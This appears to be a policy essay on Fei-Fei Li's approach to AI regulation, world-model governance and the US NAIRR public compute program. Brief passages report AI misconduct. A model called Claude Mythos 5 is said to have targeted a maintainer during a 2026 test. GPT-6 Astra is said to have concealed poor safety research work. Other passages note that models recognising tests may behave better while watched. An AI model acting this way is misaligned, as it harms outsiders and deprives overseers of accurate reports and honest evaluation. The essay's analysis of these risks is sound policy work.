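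### Reich's criticism and the evidence dilemma

Li's colleague Rob Reich, a political scientist and senior fellow at Stanford HAI, sharply criticized the mood at the Paris summit. In Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025), he said that dismissing safety concerns in order to develop AI faster "betrays a dangerous myopia". He did not name Li, who called for guardrails in the same discussion.

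Reich's criticism nevertheless applies to a step in Li's essay. He agreed with her that worries about conscious machines with free will are science fiction, but he did not conclude the same about worries over safety, and he noted that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind expected radically transformative AI soon. Li moved quickly from claiming that chatbots have no intentions to advising policymakers to ignore far-fetched scenarios. The advice does not follow, because the dangers Hinton describes do not depend on AI having an inner life.

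Reich also rejected the argument that companies promote safety in order to keep out competitors. He reasoned that safety rules could not be protecting anyone's monopoly, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had just come close to the leading American models at a fraction of the cost. This point is weaker, since a rule meant to protect a company can fail to do so. He was more convincing when he said that governments need both innovation and safety. He also praised a new project in Paris that provided free, open safety tools, which Li could support without changing any of her principles.

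A more general problem is deciding how long to wait for evidence. The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio led and 96 experts wrote, calls this the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt useless or unnecessary rules, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society exposed. Legislators learned which car safety rules to make from decades of crashes, each of which killed only a few people. An engineered pandemic could kill too many people for them to learn that way.

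Li and her co-authors accepted the dilemma and said that policymakers "should not remain idle". They also knew that industries can abuse demands for evidence. Tobacco companies used inconclusive studies to delay rules on smoking, and fossil fuel companies misled the public about climate change while their own reports predicted severe harm. Li and her co-authors proposed producing evidence faster through testing, disclosure and reporting.

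This is a good answer if the evidence can arrive in time and people can trust it, but neither is certain. The article cited press reports that companies under pressure to release models were giving testers less time. And a model that recognizes a test, as newer Claude models seem to do more often, may behave better while a regulator is testing it than it otherwise would.

A government that gets evidence faster still has to decide when to act on it. For this, Li and her co-authors pointed to "if-then" protocols, which other fields already use. A government might announce that if a model can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus, its developer must withhold it until safeguards work. People who disagree about whether this will happen in one year or twenty can still agree on the response. The article recommended such protocols but did not include any. They are probably what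 evidence-based policy most needs, because without a threshold set in advance, opponents of a rule can keep asking for more studies.

The article also makes it harder to treat loss of control as science fiction. Drawing on Bengio's report, Li and her co-authors listed scams, bias and privacy violations among the harms that AI already causes. They placed loss of control among the risks with partial and possibly increasing evidence, along with AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and large effects on jobs. Li has often named job disruption as one of the urgent problems that existential risk draws attention away from. By the article's standard, job disruption and loss of control belonged in the same category in 2025, and the right response to both was to find out more.

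### Harm before release

Application rules have another limitation, which better measurement would not remove. They apply only once somebody puts a system to a regulated use, but a developer can endanger people before then, or without ever releasing the system. Thieves may steal a model from its developer. A company may also keep its strongest model for its own staff, which leaves regulators of medicine, lending or transport with nothing to approve.

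In the British test of July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 targeted a maintainer who was neither its user nor its customer. This shows that the danger is real, and rules about uses would have offered no protection. GPT-6 Astra concealed that its work on safety research was poor. This matters most inside the laboratory, where developers may rely on such a model to help make the next one safe.

The proposals in Science cover part of this gap. If companies have to disclose their safety practices, outsiders can ask how they contain models during training and testing. But testing before release doesn't cover models that a company never releases. Li could reply that rules for laboratories would slow down useful research, and that officials understand hospitals better than training runs. Those are good reasons to limit such rules to the few companies whose experiments could hurt outsiders, but not to reject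 the rules altogether.

### World models and acting early

In July 2026, Li returned to the subject of regulation in *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a Stanford HAI policy brief she co-wrote (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026). The brief discusses how governments should handle world models, a technology Li knows firsthand. It divides these models by function, following a scheme Li had published in June. A renderer produces a scene that looks right, a simulator works out how the scene would behave, and a planner decides what a machine should do in it.

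The main concern in the brief is that a simulated world can look flawless and still be wrong. If a developer trains a self-driving car in a simulated city that understates how easily tires skid in rain, the car will learn to drive too fast in the rain. It will still pass a test in the same simulation, because the test contains the same mistake, and the error will show up only on a real wet road.

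No existing benchmark gives officials an adequate basis for judging a world model in uses where lives depend on it. Zhang and colleagues therefore want the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop better methods, and they want people other than the developer to run the tests and choose the conditions. They also say a machine should keep a timed record of what it perceived, inferred and did, so that investigators can reconstruct an accident. In their view, government agencies should use their buying power to demand independent testing and the right to inspect a seller's simulator.

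In Stanford HAI's *Why Governing World Models Is AI's Next Big Policy Challenge* (2026), Li said, "Until measurement science catches up, we must continue to require rigorous field testing." This is her best reply to the charge that evidence-based policy means waiting, because it requires the seller to supply missing evidence before people's lives depend on the product. A lack of evidence then delays the product, whereas the tobacco companies used it to delay safeguards.

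Most of this agrees with her advice in Paris. Zhang and colleagues tie safeguards to the setting where a system is deployed and make them stricter the closer it gets to physical action. They call a rigid rulebook "premature and ill-conceived" and want public money for shared data and simulators. Their early requests are largely for research funding and conditions on government purchases, which can start soon because they do not require a new regulator.

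The brief is harder to reconcile with the first Paris principle, that policymakers should look at AI as it is. General-purpose world models do not yet exist, and the planners that would control robots are the least mature of the three types. Yet Li and her colleagues warn that military robots on opposing sides could misread each other and escalate a conflict, and they want governments to act before the technology's "trajectory hardens". These warnings are forecasts, though reasonable ones, because the brief explains step by step how the harm would come about. By that standard, Li should also respond to the steps in Hinton and Bengio's scenario.

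Li had a business interest in the subject, since she was chief executive of World Labs when the brief appeared, as a note in it discloses. The brief classes her company's product, Marble, as a renderer, and says that people can judge a renderer used for concept art by how convincing it looks. That is the lightest standard in the scheme, and a young company would also gain from public data. But the scheme is reasonable apart from her business interest, because an error in a picture is usually less dangerous than an error in steering a truck. It would also subject Marble to stricter tests if someone used it to plan a real evacuation.

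The brief's main principle, that safeguards should become stricter as a system gets closer to acting in the world, may help with the problem of harm before release. A model with open internet access is already close to acting in the world, even during a test. Zhang and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, and most of their safeguards concern systems that someone buys or deploys. But a rule that took effect when a system could first affect outsiders would fit their reasoning better than one that took effect when the system got its first customer.

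## Public computing for AI research

Evidence-based policy needs people outside AI companies who can test AI systems, and those people need compute, the chips and data-center capacity for training and running models. Li has proposed for years that governments pay for compute that academic and nonprofit researchers can share, and her advice in Paris to support the whole AI ecosystem rests on this proposal. In 2024 the United States began such a program, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which Li helped design.

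### The argument from concentration

Li worries that compute, data and talent are concentrating in private companies. In her June 2026 interview with Nuwer for Scientific American, she added that federal spending on science had not increased for many years, while fields such as AI had become "extremely resource-heavy". She welcomed the innovation from company laboratories but called the concentration "not sustainable in the long term", because curiosity-driven research trains new scientists and lays the foundation for later products.

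In her 2024 interview with Issues, Li had explained what the country stands to lose. The public sector, she said, produces knowledge, educates people, and gives the public someone to trust when a technology needs an independent assessment. Her example was ibuprofen. Neither she nor most people who take it know exactly how it works, but they trust it because both public and private researchers have studied it. She wanted universities to do the same for AI. Stanford HAI was already comparing large language models, but it was "so resource-limited" that it could not do this as well as it wanted.

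A university without compute cannot check what companies say about their models, struggles to train experts who are independent of those companies, and has to give up work that has no market. In *US should help hospitals and universities build AI*, Klosowski (2026) gives the example of research on a rare condition. A hospital may hold years of useful records, and a university may have the right team, but the university lacks the computing power to run the study.

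Companies produced more than 90% of the notable AI models of 2025, according to Stanford's AI Index, which Klosowski cites. This is strong evidence that companies dominate the building of large models, but weaker evidence about the rest of science, since researchers can study models they didn't build. The task force that planned NAIRR found that compute and data were concentrated in national laboratories and "well-resourced universities" as well as large firms. Stanford is one of those universities, so public compute would probably matter most to colleges that have much less.

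Compute alone would not fix the other two shortages, of data and researchers. Companies learn from how millions of people use their products, and no public program can supply those records. A grant of computing time also cannot match a company's salaries, although it may keep some researchers who would otherwise leave for lack of computing power.

Checking companies' claims also requires access to their models. OpenAI could look back through GPT-6 Astra's training for the cause of the model's poor safety work, but an outside laboratory, even one with unlimited chips, would have needed OpenAI's permission. Public compute therefore works best alongside the disclosure rules and legal protection for testers that Li and her co-authors proposed in Science.

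### From a research cloud to NAIRR

In March 2020, Li and Etchemendy called for a "national research cloud", in which government, universities and industry would give academics affordable access to powerful computers and government datasets. Within a year, Congress passed the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which required the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much of the country's basic research, to set up a task force on the idea.

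The NAIRR Task Force began work in June 2021 with 12 members, drawn equally from academia, government and private organizations. They included Li and Andrew Moore, a vice president at Google Cloud. The task force delivered its final report, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem*, in January 2023.

Under the plan, researchers would apply through a single website, and an independent operator would provide time on machines from various suppliers, including commercial clouds, rather than on one giant government computer. The website would also offer datasets, software and training. Ordinary research would run in an open zone, while a secure zone would hold legally protected data, such as medical records.

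The task force estimated the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. Of this, $2.25 billion would pay for computing, data and other resources, in rounds of $750 million every two years to keep the equipment up to date. The operator would need another $55 million to $65 million a year. The task force also budgeted $5 million a year for outsiders to evaluate the program.

NSF launched a pilot in January 2024 with partners that included Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft (Government Executive, 2026). The first 35 projects, announced that May, covered subjects such as deepfake detection, AI safety and medical diagnosis. By September 2026 the pilot had supported more than 800 research projects and had over 25 private partners, according to NSF. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, counts about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states. These totals are good evidence of demand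 but weak evidence of results, because they cover who received access and not what anyone discovered with it.

### Money and legislation in 2026

The pilot was due to end in January 2026, but NSF is now making NAIRR permanent. On 1 September it announced an operations center, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The center will run the website, connect researchers with suppliers and train users. Its award is $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year, about an eighth of the minimum the task force thought an operator would need. None of the money can pay for research or new machines, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, a summary of the call for proposals.

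NAIRR's overall budget is also far below the task force's plan, which averages about $430 million a year. Congress provided $30 million for fiscal year 2026, according to a summary by the University of Colorado. Some related money comes through other programs, such as the $100 million NSF announced in August for state and regional hubs that will expand access to compute.

NSF's budget is uncertain. The Association of American Universities reported that the White House requested $3.9 billion for the agency for fiscal year 2027, a 54% cut that would also affect AI programs. Congress rejected a cut of similar size for 2026 and gave NSF $8.75 billion, 3.4% less than the year before.

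NAIRR also lacks a law of its own. Members of both parties introduced the CREATE AI Act in July 2023 to provide one. Committees in both chambers had approved it by September 2024, Axios reported, but it went no further in that Congress. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Don Beyer, a Democrat, reintroduced it in March 2025, and four senators introduced their own version in April 2026. On 25 June the House science committee approved the House bill 29 to 0. Obernolte's argument for it was close to Li's. He feared that advanced research "might only be done behind closed doors by large companies", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

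The bill's low cost probably helped. The House Science Committee took up the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026), which authorizes no particular sum. NAIRR would rely on resources from federal agencies, states, companies and nonprofits, and NSF could charge fees for use beyond a free tier. When the sponsors first added donations to the bill, they presented them as a way to avoid large new federal spending, according to the Computing Research Association's *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025).

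Under the same text, NSF would establish NAIRR only if its director judged the pilot "successful", a word the bill does not define. Li's principles suggest that Congress could improve on this by asking how many evaluations, datasets or findings the pilot produced that researchers could not have produced without it.

By early September the House had taken no further action on the bill, according to LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025). MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Renew Their Push to Codify NAIRR* noted that the bill will expire unless both chambers pass it by the end of December. Obernolte has also put NAIRR into a draft AI framework that would override many state AI laws. If Congress will pass NAIRR only as part of that framework, supporters of public compute will have to decide whether to accept a much more contentious measure to get it.

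### What the money can buy

Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in one quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). At that rate, the task force's six-year budget equals about two days of Nvidia's revenue, and NAIRR's $30 million for 2026 equals a little over half an hour. Most of Nvidia's revenue comes from data centers, so it gives a fair idea of how much companies are spending on compute.

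No public program of this size could train a model to rival the best commercial ones, but much useful research costs far less. To find out whether a medical AI system misses more strokes on older scanners, a team needs scans, doctors who can label them and a modest number of chips for a few weeks. Interpretability researchers, who study the calculations inside a model to explain its behavior, can work on smaller models that developers have published.

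Public money can also pay for models of moderate size. NSF contributed $75 million and Nvidia $77 million to a project led by the Allen Institute for AI to develop fully open models for science. At that combined cost of $152 million, one of the task force's $750 million rounds would pay for about five such projects.

However, findings from smaller models do not always apply to larger ones. A university team studying the earlier OpenAI model would have found almost no sign of GPT-6 Astra's problem. Public compute can support basic science and tests of products in use, but it cannot replace access to the most advanced models.

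An obvious objection is that NAIRR is too small to matter. If NSF divided the $30 million budget for 2026 among the 800 projects the pilot has supported, each would receive less than $40,000, not counting partners' donations. That could be very valuable to a doctoral student but nearly useless to a group that wants to test a company's claims thoroughly. The task force wanted NAIRR to serve many users and also let some of them train models that need a lot of computing power, but the budget is too small to do much of both. Funding a few evaluation teams well would fit Li's ibuprofen argument better, while making many small awards would fit her argument about education.

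Britain has been more ambitious for its size. Salmon (2026) reports in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* that Britain put £250 million into the first stage of its own AI Research Resource, which built supercomputers at Cambridge and Bristol, and last year pledged more than £1 billion to expand the program. The government aims to make it twenty times larger by 2030. Governments do not always keep such promises, and British politicians have argued at length over whether the money for another supercomputer in Edinburgh had been set aside. Even so, the British plan suggests that NAIRR's budget reflects a political choice more than a limit on what a government can afford.

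### Who gains from public compute

More funding would strengthen a different objection. In 2021, when the task force asked for public comments, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argued that a national research resource could entrench those companies' power. If the government rents computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft to make universities less dependent on them, its money still goes to those companies.

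The objection has become stronger since then, because NAIRR now relies on donated computing time as well as purchases. Companies can stop donating, and a researcher who depends on a company's credits may hesitate to publish a harsh evaluation of its models, even if the company never complains.

Universities can avoid the cloud companies by running their own machines, as the centers in San Diego and Texas already do, but avoiding the chipmakers is harder. Bristol's publicly funded supercomputer, for example, runs on Nvidia chips. But scientists buy most of their equipment from companies, and this does little harm as long as the seller has no influence over what they study or publish. The terms of the contract therefore matter more than who made the machine. Klosowski wants agreements between partners to state what each one gets back. NAIRR's agreements should also guarantee researchers the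 right to publish bad results about a supplier's products. With that protection, AI Now's objection supports public ownership and careful contracts, but it is a much weaker argument against public compute itself.

Wider access could also help someone develop dangerous capabilities, such as a model that assists in designing a virus. Li's article in Science uses the idea of marginal risk, which in this case is the risk NAIRR would add to what a criminal can already do. For most kinds of misuse, it would add very little. People can already rent chips and download capable models without applying to a federal program. Under the House text, NAIRR's users would have to belong to an eligible American institution, such as a university, a nonprofit or a small business with federal funding.

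Specialized biological models are a harder case, because even a small model can be dangerous. The task force's proposed ethics review was to consider privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, so reviewers might not ask about viruses. NSF could have biosecurity experts examine the few projects that raise this concern. This would cost little and leave most researchers unaffected, so the risk is a reason to screen some projects rather than to keep NAIRR small.

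### Li's interest as an AMD executive

Li now works for AMD, which could profit from her proposal because it would be an obvious supplier for a larger NAIRR. AMD competes with Nvidia in AI chips and already supplies the processors for Frontier and El Capitan, two supercomputers at US national laboratories.

Li's new job at AMD cannot explain her position, since she and Etchemendy made their proposal more than six years before she joined the company. The sums are also modest for a chipmaker, as AMD agreed to buy World Labs for more than three times NAIRR's proposed six-year budget.

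Li's employer matters more when she advises on how to divide the money. NAIRR can spend it on chips, or on staff, datasets and negotiating access to companies' models. Of these, AMD sells only the chips. For independent checks on the most advanced systems, access to the models is scarcer than chips, and Li's advice would be more persuasive if she argued for spending that did not benefit her employer.
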